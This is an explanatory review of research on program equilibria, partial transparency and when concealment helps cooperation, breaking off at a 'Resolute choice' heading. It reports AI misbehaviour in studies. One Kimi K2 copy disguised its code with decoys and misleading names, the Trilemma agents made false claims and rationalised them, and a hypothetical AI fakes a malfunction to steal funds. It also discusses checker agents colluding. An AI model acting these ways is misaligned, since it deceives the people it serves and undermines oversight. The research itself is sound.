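Agents rarely see each other's full code. They may be able to test each other with questions, or may know only that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program limited information about its opponent and asked when that information makes a difference.

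Their answer depends on whether players have *undetectable deviations*. A player has them if, for any program they might submit, any information it might receive about its opponent, and any action, they could instead submit a program that looks the same to the other side but takes that action when given that information. The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the equilibria of the original game in which nobody randomises. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

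To prove this, suppose Rose and Bill have submitted programs that both hand over their caps. Rose then replaces hers with one that keeps her cap but gives Bill's program the same information as before, so his program still hands over his cap. Rose now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair of programs wasn't an equilibrium. The original game's equilibria remain equilibria because players can submit programs that ignore the information they receive and play the original strategies.

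According to the theorem, a lot of information can be worthless. Bill might know who wrote Rose's program, what language it is in, and every line except the one that decides about the cap. If she can change that line without his noticing, he can't make his help depend on hers. Soares set a similar condition for the information people leak. In Capraro and Halpern's model, Rose corresponds to a player who believes her partner has no chance of noticing a change of plan.

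For example, if Bill can only test Rose's program on sample cases, she can submit one that helps in those cases and defects in others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real interaction.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that see only a single number measuring how similar they are to each other. It proves that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code.

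### Acting on an uncertain reading

To measure how much transparency cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues built a game with eight programs. Its payoffs are the same as in the example with the caps.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
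| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it |

A program in this game receives a *belief* instead of its opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight programs that the opponent might be. The program applies its usual rule to each candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches its *caution* level, a number between 0 and 1.

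The belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. A candidate at distance *d* from the real opponent gets a weight proportional to e^(−*d*/*T*). When *T* is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on the real opponent. When *T* is very large, all eight candidates get almost the same weight. There are two measures of distance. The *behavioural* distance between two programs is the number of opponents, out of eight, against which they act differently. The *syntactic* distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its size.

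Suppose two DupocBots meet, the distance is behavioural and *T* is 1. The published table of outcomes implies that each bot's belief is 67% DupocBot, 9% each for TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, 3% DefectBot, and about 2% for the other three combined. DupocBot would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together account for 77% of the belief, so the two bots cooperate if their caution is 0.7 and defect if it is 0.8. DupocBot has also lost its guarantee against exploitation, because its real opponent may not be one of the candidates it counts, all of which would cooperate with it.

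The *transparency level*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. Eight equally likely programs have 3 bits of uncertainty, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits, about as much as a choice among three equally likely programs. In the example with two DupocBots, the level is about 0.54.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

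At full transparency, the game has three groups of equilibria. In the first, the players always cooperate, and both choose DupocBot with a probability of at least one in nine. In the second, they always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 11 times out of 18.

The researchers simulated a population in which programs that earn more than average become more common, to find out which equilibrium it would reach. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which earn as much as it does once the exploiters are gone.

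The result depends somewhat on which programs are in the game. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of the trolls cooperates with every program except DupocBot. This raises DefectBot's payoff and lowers DupocBot's, so a population that is mostly DefectBots can stay near full defection for a very long time.

They then varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and found a sharp threshold at each caution level. For example, at caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

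| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs with a caution of 0.5 can cooperate with very little information about each other. A transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely programs. Programs that require certainty need full transparency, because they won't cooperate if they assign any probability to a candidate they would defect against.

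Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, with three exceptions, all involving behavioural signals. These occur at a transparency of 0.03 with caution 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 with caution 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 with caution 0.9. In these cases the populations never settle but cycle among four programs, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. In these narrow ranges, a little more transparency would reduce cooperation until transparency reached the threshold.

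Partial transparency can also change which programs sustain cooperation. In the example with a transparency of 0.54, two DupocBots with caution 0.8 defect, but two TitForTatBots cooperate because they assign 86% probability to candidates they would cooperate with. At full transparency, the pair of TitForTatBots isn't stable, since OBot can exploit TitForTatBot. At 0.54, OBot can't do this, because it behaves so much like DefectBot that TitForTatBot assigns only 76% probability to candidates it would cooperate with. Partial transparency doesn't increase cooperation overall, because DupocBot already sustains full cooperation at full transparency.

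So agents can tolerate some opacity, and less cautious agents can tolerate a lot, but in this model no amount of opacity produces more mutual cooperation than full transparency. This result covers only eight programs in one game, and in some other games being able to simulate a partner can do harm. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency helps in general, since better information changes how programs behave as well as what they can detect. When agents are supposed to check one another, cooperation between them is unwelcome, so these results are a reason to limit what they can learn about each other.

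The thresholds also depend on how simply the programs use their information. At any transparency above 0, a program's belief gives the most weight to its real opponent, since no other program is at distance zero from that opponent. A program that assumed its opponent was the likeliest candidate would therefore always be right, but none of the eight programs does this. The thresholds apply to these cautious programs, and better-designed ones might cooperate with much less transparency.

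### An open question about proof length

Some of these results rest on an assumption about logic. When DupocBot meets DBot, DBot cooperates because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that DBot will cooperate. But DBot cooperates only because DupocBot's search fails when it faces DefectBot. DupocBot therefore needs a proof of at most *k* characters that its search against DefectBot, through all proofs of up to *k* characters, finds nothing.

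Such a proof would also show that the system contains no contradiction of roughly that length, because a contradiction would let the system prove anything, including what the search was looking for. The system can prove this for any given length, but logicians don't know how long the shortest proof is. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that it is too long for DupocBot to find, so DupocBot defects and exploits DBot. The same question arises when DupocBot meets EBot.

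They repeated the analysis assuming that the proof does fit. In that case both pairs cooperate, and at full transparency 959 of 1,000 populations reach full cooperation while 41 remain stuck in defection. When programs see each other only in part, high transparency still sustains full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, some ranges of low transparency also have cooperative equilibria, with gaps above them that have none. The conclusion that cooperation persists at high transparency is therefore better supported than the exact thresholds.

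### Language models that submit programs

A language model's decisions come from billions of numerical parameters, which another agent can't usefully read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have models write their strategies as ordinary code, which other models can interpret and respond to even if the models themselves stay opaque. They tested the method on tasks where the main problem is coordination, and they credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, with the idea of using language models this way.

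Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models read strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The code was completely open, but the models still misread some of it, so in practice the programs were translucent in Gauthier's sense. If a reader with 88% accuracy misjudged cooperators and cheats equally often, constraint would be the better disposition in the caps game once about 8% of the population had it.

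The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. While writing, each copy could see its opponent's program from the previous stage, and during play the programs could read each other's current code. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense.

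The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The models still reacted to each other between stages. A second model judged that only 9.9% of the later strategies were developed independently of the opponent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which don't need to read any code.

Deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. In simulations of a changing population based on these scores, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers displaced every other type, even with open code.

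These experiments don't show how much the open code contributed to cooperation. The players met repeatedly, so they could have sustained cooperation by reciprocating past moves, and the researchers did not run a version with hidden code for comparison. The same problem affects another experiment, in which the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The pairs had no chance to agree on a text, but they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. This suggests that models can avoid CliqueBot's fragility, but the prompt also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, which could produce the same pattern.

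One of the deceptive copies planned a Coin Game program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It gave instructions to disguise this as a simple rule of heading for the nearest coin, using a decoy function, misleading comments and harmless-looking names. The finished program left out the decoy and the comments, but it kept the bland names and reused parts of the opponent's code to look familiar. Names alone are probably a weak disguise against a capable reader, since scrambling all of them lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only about four percentage points.

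## When it helps to hide one's reasoning from others

In the game with eight programs, no degree of partial transparency produced more mutual cooperation than full transparency. In other games, some degree of partial transparency does. Voters mark their ballots in private, and house sellers don't reveal the lowest price they would take. Few people think this secrecy makes voters or sellers worse partners.

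*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in the bank. A company called Bobble offers her an AI system that would use the money to earn another $50,000 for her and Bobble to split. But Bobble could also instruct the system to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she leaves her money in the bank and neither earns anything.

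Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to run Bobble in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see what it will do. The game gains an equilibrium in which she tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Bobble gets $150,000 from cheating only when she doesn't test, so cheating earns it $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Testing saves Alice $100,000 when Bobble cheats, or $7,000 per test on average, which equals the cost of the test. On average, she ends up $16,250 better off and Bobble $25,000 better off. If testing cost only $1,000, she would test just as often, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time.

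Kovařík and colleagues proved that this holds more generally. If distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. Simulation can do harm when the simulated player has something else to protect.

### When reading a partner does harm

Suppose two people can start a business that brings each of them 100. One will keep her share in an account with a four-letter password, and her partner can try to guess it. A right guess raises his payoff to 200 and leaves her with −10. A wrong guess sends him to jail, which gives him −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and she can safely go into business with him. But if he could simulate her choice of password at a cost of less than the 100 he would steal, he would take her money. She foresees this and turns him down,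 so both miss out on the 100. She could safely let him read her intentions as a business partner, as long as he couldn't also read the password.

When one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in a guessing game for money, simulating the other player can only help the one who does it. In some other games, it hurts the one who does it. In the game below, Rose chooses a row and Bill chooses a column, and each cell shows Rose's payoff first.

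| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Rose can't read Bill, he chooses left, which gives him 1 more than right does, whatever she chooses. She therefore chooses down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If she is certain to read his choice before she moves, he can commit himself to right, and he does. Her best reply is then up, so she gets 1 and he gets 2.

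Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has read the other then does whatever is best for herself, so nobody in their model makes a threat that she would rather not carry out. Extortion depends on such threats. Suppose a gang demands 2 from each shopkeeper and smashes the windows of those who refuse, which costs the gang 1 each time. If the gang can't tell who will give in, the threats are profitable only if more than a third of shopkeepers do. When a quarter would give in, the gang threatens nobody, so opacity protects the shopkeepers who would have paid, whom a gang that could read them would have singled out. When half would give in, the gang threatens everyone, and opacity hurts the shopkeepers who refuse, because a gang that could read them would have left them alone.

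The secret ballot protects voters because nobody has much reason to bribe or threaten someone who can't prove how she voted. The secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to show their ballots, an employer could demand to see them.

Hiding what you know can help you in a bargain even when nobody makes threats. In economics, a *principal* is someone on whose behalf another person, the *agent*, acts. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) starts from the premise that a principal who learns everything about an agent will offer terms that leave him no better off than if he had refused. Suppose a client values a repair at $1,400. The job will cost the builder either $600 or $900, both equally likely, and only he knows which. The client makes a single offer. If she offers $900, he always accepts and she gains $500. If she offers $600, he accepts half the time and she gains $400 on average.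 So she offers $900, and a builder with low costs makes a profit of $300. If she could read his mind, she would offer exactly what the job costs him, and he would never make a profit.

But opacity can also prevent the deal. If the repair is worth only $1,000 to her, she gains $200 on average by offering $600 and $100 by offering $900. So she offers $600, and half the time the repair doesn't happen, even though it is worth more than it costs.

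### Disclosing private information on condition

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) look for a way to avoid such losses. In their example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory, and the two go to war if the second country refuses. Only the second country knows how strong its army is.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The second country would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one, so these are the smallest shares they would accept. The first country thinks there is a one in four chance that the second is strong. If it offers 0.2 and the second country is weak, the offer is accepted and the first country keeps 0.8. If the second country is strong, it fights, and the first country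 gets 0.2 on average. The first country therefore expects 0.65 from offering 0.2, but would keep only 0.4 if it offered 0.6 to avoid war. It makes the lower offer, and if the second country is strong, they fight a war that wastes 0.2 in total.

Game theorists have shown that, under a range of conditions, countries, job candidates and others who can prove how strong they are will all do so, a process called *unraveling*. For example, suppose three job candidates have test scores of 9, 6 and 3, and an employer who sees none of the results assumes 6 for each. The best candidate shows hers. The employer now assumes 4.5 for the other two, so the middle candidate shows his as well, and the employer can then infer the third candidate's score from her silence. Unraveling can fail when disclosing has drawbacks of its own, or when the silent party may have no proof to show. The ability to disclose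 can also be a disadvantage. According to *From Design to Disclosure*, in some equilibria a party with hard evidence is worse off than if she had no way of showing it.

In the war example, unraveling fails because the second country has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it won't guess. But inspectors assessing the second country's army would also find the weak point, which would make an attack worthwhile. If the second country is strong, it therefore keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

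DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for each side to submit a commitment device, such as a computer program, that discloses information only if the other side's device meets its conditions. The second country's device would admit the inspectors only if the first country's device had already bound the first country to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. They might agree that the second country gets a share of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The first country would then expect 0.675 instead of 0.65, and the second would get 0.7 instead of 0.6 if strong and the same as before if weak. If either side submitted a different device, the other would disclose nothing and fight.

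They proved that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others were punishing it. Efficient outcomes, in which nobody could get more without someone else getting less, are always attainable. The devices must withhold private information from anyone who breaks the arrangement. In an earlier proposal by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, the devices disclosed this information unconditionally, which left the punishing player open to exploitation.

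Devices that recognise only exact copies of each other are as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted Oesterheld's program, which occasionally cooperates without checking its opponent. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If it skips the check 1% of the time, a cheating opponent can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

A harder problem is that anyone who reads a program to check its commitments may also find the secret in its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the commitments and the secret in separate modules. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to share. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no human institution or AI system at the time of their writing was capable of such transparency and commitment.

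### Experts whose clients watch them work

Economists have a general argument for openness. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that more information never hurts a principal who has to motivate an agent and can make the agent's pay depend on what she observes. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) considers experts who care about their reputation and whose pay can't depend on what the principal observes. He distinguishes between seeing the consequences of an expert's action and seeing the action itself.

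His example, retold here with fund managers, assumes that the market crashes in half of all years and that half of all managers are good. A good manager always foresees a crash, but in calm years his forecast is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's forecast is never better than a coin toss. Each manager must decide whether to sell or hold without knowing which kind he is.

If investors see only whether the decision turned out to be right, a manager protects his reputation best by following his own judgment. On average, managers are right 3/4 of the time before a crash and 1/2 of the time in calm years, or 5/8 of the time overall. Investors' estimate of the probability that their manager is good rises from 1/2 to 3/5 if he was right and falls to 1/3 if he was wrong.

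Now suppose investors can also see whether he sold or held, and expect him to follow his judgment. If he sold before a crash, the probability that he is good rises to 2/3. If he held, he is certainly bad. In a calm year, the probability stays at 1/2 whatever he did. Selling makes him look better than holding if a crash comes and no worse if it doesn't, so every manager sells, whatever he thinks. Managers are then right only half the time, and investors learn nothing about them.

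The result depends on selling being much better evidence of ability than holding. If good managers also recognised at least three out of four calm years, all managers would follow their own judgment even under observation, and investors would gain by seeing their decisions. It also matters that investors can see how the decision turned out, because a manager who sells against his own judgment then risks a visible failure. The easier the results are to observe, the safer it is to reveal decisions as well. Prat notes that governments with freedom-of-information laws commonly keep working papers secret until they have made the decision.

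The evidence from real funds is only suggestive. Prat cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although pension fund clients monitored their managers more closely and asked them to explain their strategies. Prat's model predicts this, but the two kinds of funds may differ in other ways. His advice to make results visible also has exceptions. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, even seeing the consequences can leave the principal worse off.

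In Prat's model, investors see what a manager does but not why. A manager who could prove that his judgment was sound wouldn't have to sell to look clever, so the model supports hiding actions more than hiding reasons. People usually defend hiding reasons by arguing that it protects candour. In its 1974 ruling on Richard Nixon's tapes, the US Supreme Court observed that people who expect their remarks to become public may be less candid out of concern for appearances. The court still ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes.

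### Threats that depend on not knowing

In Prat's model, a manager follows his judgment only if he expects investors not to look at what he did. Once he has followed it, though, they are tempted to look because they would learn more about him. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, similarly found that easier access to information about an agent's performance can make it harder for a principal to commit to a threat, and so weaken the agent's incentives.

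Suppose, for example, that an employer and a new worker both think there is an even chance that the worker is able. If he works hard, his project succeeds with probability 0.9 if he is able and 0.5 if he isn't. If he is lazy, both probabilities fall by 0.3. Working hard lowers his payoff by 2, and keeping his job raises it by 10.

Suppose the employer sees only whether the project succeeded. If she expects hard work and the project fails, the probability that the worker is able drops to one in six. A new worker is more likely to be able, so she will fire him. Working hard raises his chance of keeping the job from 0.4 to 0.7, which is worth 3 to him, more than the 2 he loses by making the effort.

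If an employer can find out for free whether a worker is able, she will keep an able worker even after a failure, because she will know he was unlucky, and fire one who isn't able even after a success. Hard work then no longer affects whether the worker keeps his job, so he stops working hard and the project's chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If the employer had stayed ignorant of his ability, her threat to fire him after a failure would have remained credible. But she would also have fired some able workers, so ignorance doesn't always benefit her overall.

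*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves a related result for simple signalling games in which the receiver has two possible responses. By choosing to see less, the receiver can do as well as if she could commit in advance to a way of responding. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that reducing the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentives to reveal what he knows.

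### Whether demands for openness damage trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a broader case against transparency in her Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002). She argued that deception damages trust but secrecy often doesn't. Demands for openness remove secrecy, but they may leave deception untouched or even encourage it, because people who know that everything they write will become public have a reason to be bland or evasive.

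In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen (2022) makes a related argument about experts, who often act on reasons that only other experts can fully understand. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it. If she must justify each decision to people without her training, she can make up a reason they will accept, which gives the public a false account. Or she can do only what she can justify to them, and the patient loses the benefit of her skill.

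One objection is that a quack can also say that outsiders wouldn't understand. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and he sees a trade-off. Some of the loss can be avoided if other experts examine the reasons and the public sees the results, but this works badly when the experts share a bias or the results take decades to appear. O'Neill's argument also needs a limit, because she wants people to be able to check what others tell them, and they can't do that if the records are secret.

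### Withholding and misleading

O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception applies to all these cases. A person *withholds* information when she doesn't share it and others know, or could reasonably expect, that she may be keeping it from them. She *misleads* them when she tries to make them believe something false, whether by lying or by choosing true statements that give a false impression. The voter and the builder only need to withhold information. If the builder swears that the job will cost him $900 when it will cost $600, he is misleading the client, and she has a reason to discount what he tells her next time.

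In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot, telling some players the truth about their partner and misleading others. Bots that people believed were human got more cooperation than human partners did, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot. Researchers often cite this experiment in favour of opacity, but it tested deception about a partner's identity, so it shows little about hiding how a partner reasons. People also did not necessarily distrust the bots. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus and colleagues found that people in one-shot games expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but were less willing to cooperate in return. These experiments predate today's language models, and people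 may treat machines differently now that they use them every day.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests whether AI agents can keep a secret without misleading anyone. In a simulated company, four employees have their personal agents divide up two tasks. Alice and Carol have each told a colleague in private that they refuse to work with Bob, who has repeatedly harassed people. Bob must do the first task, and either Alice or Carol must join him. Each agent can read its own user's messages and has been told not to reveal anything private. Another agent keeps asking for the real reason behind each preference.

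Alice's agent can invent a reason, reveal the true one, decline to give any, or accept the task with Bob. Declining is honest and keeps the secret, but the work remains unassigned unless Carol's agent gives in. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for a total of 140 agents representing Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. To do so, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task when she had written that she wasn't. Another 66 used true statements to pass off some other consideration as the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither, and most of those declined to explain.

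Instructions to keep secrets made agents less likely to reveal them but more likely to mislead someone. With no such instruction, 71% of agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob. The standard instruction reduced this to 29% and a stricter one to 1%. The share of agents that misled nobody fell from 38% with no instruction to about 20% with either instruction. Agents also revealed some of the secrets by implication. They tended to check that a message didn't name Bob, and then wrote that the pairing on his task was out of the question.

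Telling the agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce false claims. In the main experiment, 41 agents made false claims. Of these, 20 had noted in their reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those 20 then convinced themselves that the objection didn't hold, much as people sometimes deceive themselves about their motives.

The concealment usually didn't get the work assigned either. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, and the others usually failed because neither agent would give way. Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario and designed it to be difficult, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The models also behaved differently when the pressure changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misled nobody in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment. In a variant with a stricter secrecy instruction, a colleague offered Alice a meeting that clashed with Bob's, and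 the model used it as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no objection to Bob, her agents usually asked the colleague to move the meeting.

The researchers had also told the agents not to wait for their users' approval. This removed an easy way out, since in an ordinary office Alice's agent could have said that it needed to speak to Alice first.

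## Whether ignorance of one's own motives makes a commitment hold

House sellers and voters gain by keeping something from other people. In *The Friendly Telepath Problems*, Zarncke argues that people also become better partners by not fully knowing what drives them. The argument has four steps:

1. People who want to cooperate need a simple way to predict each other, so they rely on lasting dispositions.
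2. A sign of a disposition is good evidence only if the person who gives it can't rewrite it on demand.
3. People who don't know why they behave predictably can't systematically change that behaviour.
4. So not knowing one's own motives makes one's commitments believable.

Zarncke illustrates the first step with a four-month-old baby. Her parent can't look into her mind but learns to tell a hungry cry from a tired one. The example also fits the second step, because a baby that young can't choose a cry for the effect it will have.

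The first two steps seem right. The third is more doubtful, because it infers what people can do from what they know.

### Schelling on the advantages of weakness

Zarncke refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that weakness can help a bargainer. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he only says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying, so he would refuse. Once the seller sees the bet, he can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

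The buyer knows exactly what binds him, since he arranged the bet himself. His position is strong because he has visibly given up a choice. But it depends on the bet, and Schelling notes that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to call the bet off.

Ignorance can help too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that someone who faces a threat isn't always better off with complete information or full command of his own actions. A driver who has clearly seen a policeman's signal and ignores it will get a ticket, but one who avoids looking may not, because the policeman takes him to be stupid rather than defiant. Children avoid a parent's warning glance for the same reason.

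But the driver and the children avoid learning what someone else demands of them. They know their own motives well enough, which is why they look away. And their ignorance helps them only if the other side knows about it. If a blackmailer wrongly believes that his letter has arrived, he may carry out his threat, and both sides lose.

Schelling adds that nobody can persuasively commit himself to forget something. Companies that want to pool their trade secrets for industry statistics therefore give them to a bureau that destroys the individual figures after adding them up. People have no similar way to erase what they know about themselves, so someone who wanted to reassure a partner by becoming unaware of his own motives would have trouble doing it and more trouble proving it.

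Zarncke also quotes a LessWrong user, Shockwave, who cites Schelling for the view that people with irrational, compelling commitments are more trustworthy than people who calculate. We would rather live with someone who would never murder us than with someone who would do it whenever it seemed to be for the best. That is plausible, but the first person may be fully aware of his horror of killing, and he reassures us because he can't reason his way out of it.

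### Ignorance without inability

Knowing about a fear of heights or a tendency to blush doesn't enable a person to get rid of it, and the same is true of motives that other people rely on. A father who knows that he loves his daughter couldn't stop loving her by tomorrow, so his neighbours can count on him to look after her however well he understands himself.

People can also be ignorant of a motive that is easy to change. Suppose a shop assistant always gives customers honest advice. She thinks this is simply how she is, but she does it because her manager praises her for it. If a new manager praises high sales instead, her advice may get worse without her deciding to change it. Her ignorance makes it harder for her to change the habit on purpose, but it doesn't stop other people from changing it, and may even make it easier for them, since she has no reason to be on her guard.

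A promise can also fail while the disposition behind it stays the same. If Rose gives in to temptation just once, she can keep her own cap after getting Bill's, without having to find out why she is usually cooperative and retrain herself. Zarncke's third step rules out systematic change but not single lapses, and in a one-off exchange a single lapse is all Bill has to fear.

Sometimes a person needs to know her motives to keep her word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how people commonly prefer a large, late reward to a small, early one until the small one is near, and then switch.

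Suppose Rose promises to help Bill paint his house ten days from now. She could spend that day at the beach instead, which would be worth 50 to her. If she helps him, he will repay her three days later with something worth 100. She discounts the future by dividing each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait. Today the beach is worth 4.5 to her and Bill's repayment 7.1, so her promise is sincere. When the day comes, the beach is worth 50 and the repayment 25, so she goes to the beach.

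If Rose knows that she is like this, she can leave her car with Bill the night before. If she doesn't, she will probably go on making sincere promises and breaking them.

### Keeping a commitment as a policy

A reader commenting on Zarncke's post agreed that rigid commitments help people cooperate, and that people might make them rigid by putting them beyond their own conscious reach. But the reader objected that this gives people an incentive to be irrational and makes some useful thoughts impossible. Someone could instead see a commitment clearly, be able to change it, and leave it alone as a matter of policy. For example, the reader was confident that a roommate would not commit murder even to become very rich. The roommate is capable of it but considers more than the immediate gain.

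Zarncke accepted this alternative and called the original idea "too simplistic". On the revised view, practice and reward turn people's long-term reasoning into habits, which they can't retrain in the middle of a conversation. The habit therefore produces the response, and the other person can see this. Zarncke granted that the barrier is a lack of time, not opacity, but thought opacity still plays an indirect part.

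Given this concession, ignorance matters less than the original argument implied. Suppose Bill has to hand over his cap first, and that if Rose understood her motives, she would have a one in ten chance of dropping her cooperative disposition before Tuesday. Bill can then expect 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7. If she didn't understand them, he could expect 2 at most, so her ignorance is worth no more than 0.3 to him. If understanding her motives gave her a nine in ten chance of dropping the disposition, he would expect −0.7, and her ignorance could be worth as much as 2.7. Bill gains less from Rose's ignorance when a habit is hard to change quickly, because her ignorance protects him only against changes that knowledge would let her make.

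The reader's alternative also has a gap. The roommate has long-term reasons to behave, such as staying out of prison, but someone who can see and edit their own commitments may still break one when they expect no later consequences.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) describes a case in which people seem unable to commit themselves because they can see what they will later have reason to do. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

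By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that, so you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to do it. You can already see this at midnight. If you plan to form the intention then and change your mind in the morning, you don't really intend to drink. So you can't easily form the intention, even though it would make you rich and you are able to swallow the toxin. Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like, because our reasons for acting limit our intentions as evidence limits our beliefs.

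The billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. It also forbids hypnosis and forgetting the main facts. Forgetting would probably help, because if you came to believe that you had to drink the toxin to get the money, you could easily intend to drink it. So ignorance can make a commitment possible, as Zarncke suggests. But you would have forgotten how the deal works while still knowing what you wanted and why.

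Kavka also mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could understand himself completely and still win the money, because he could foresee that his pride would give him a reason to drink the toxin. Self-knowledge is an obstacle only for people who foresee having no such reason.

### Resolute choice

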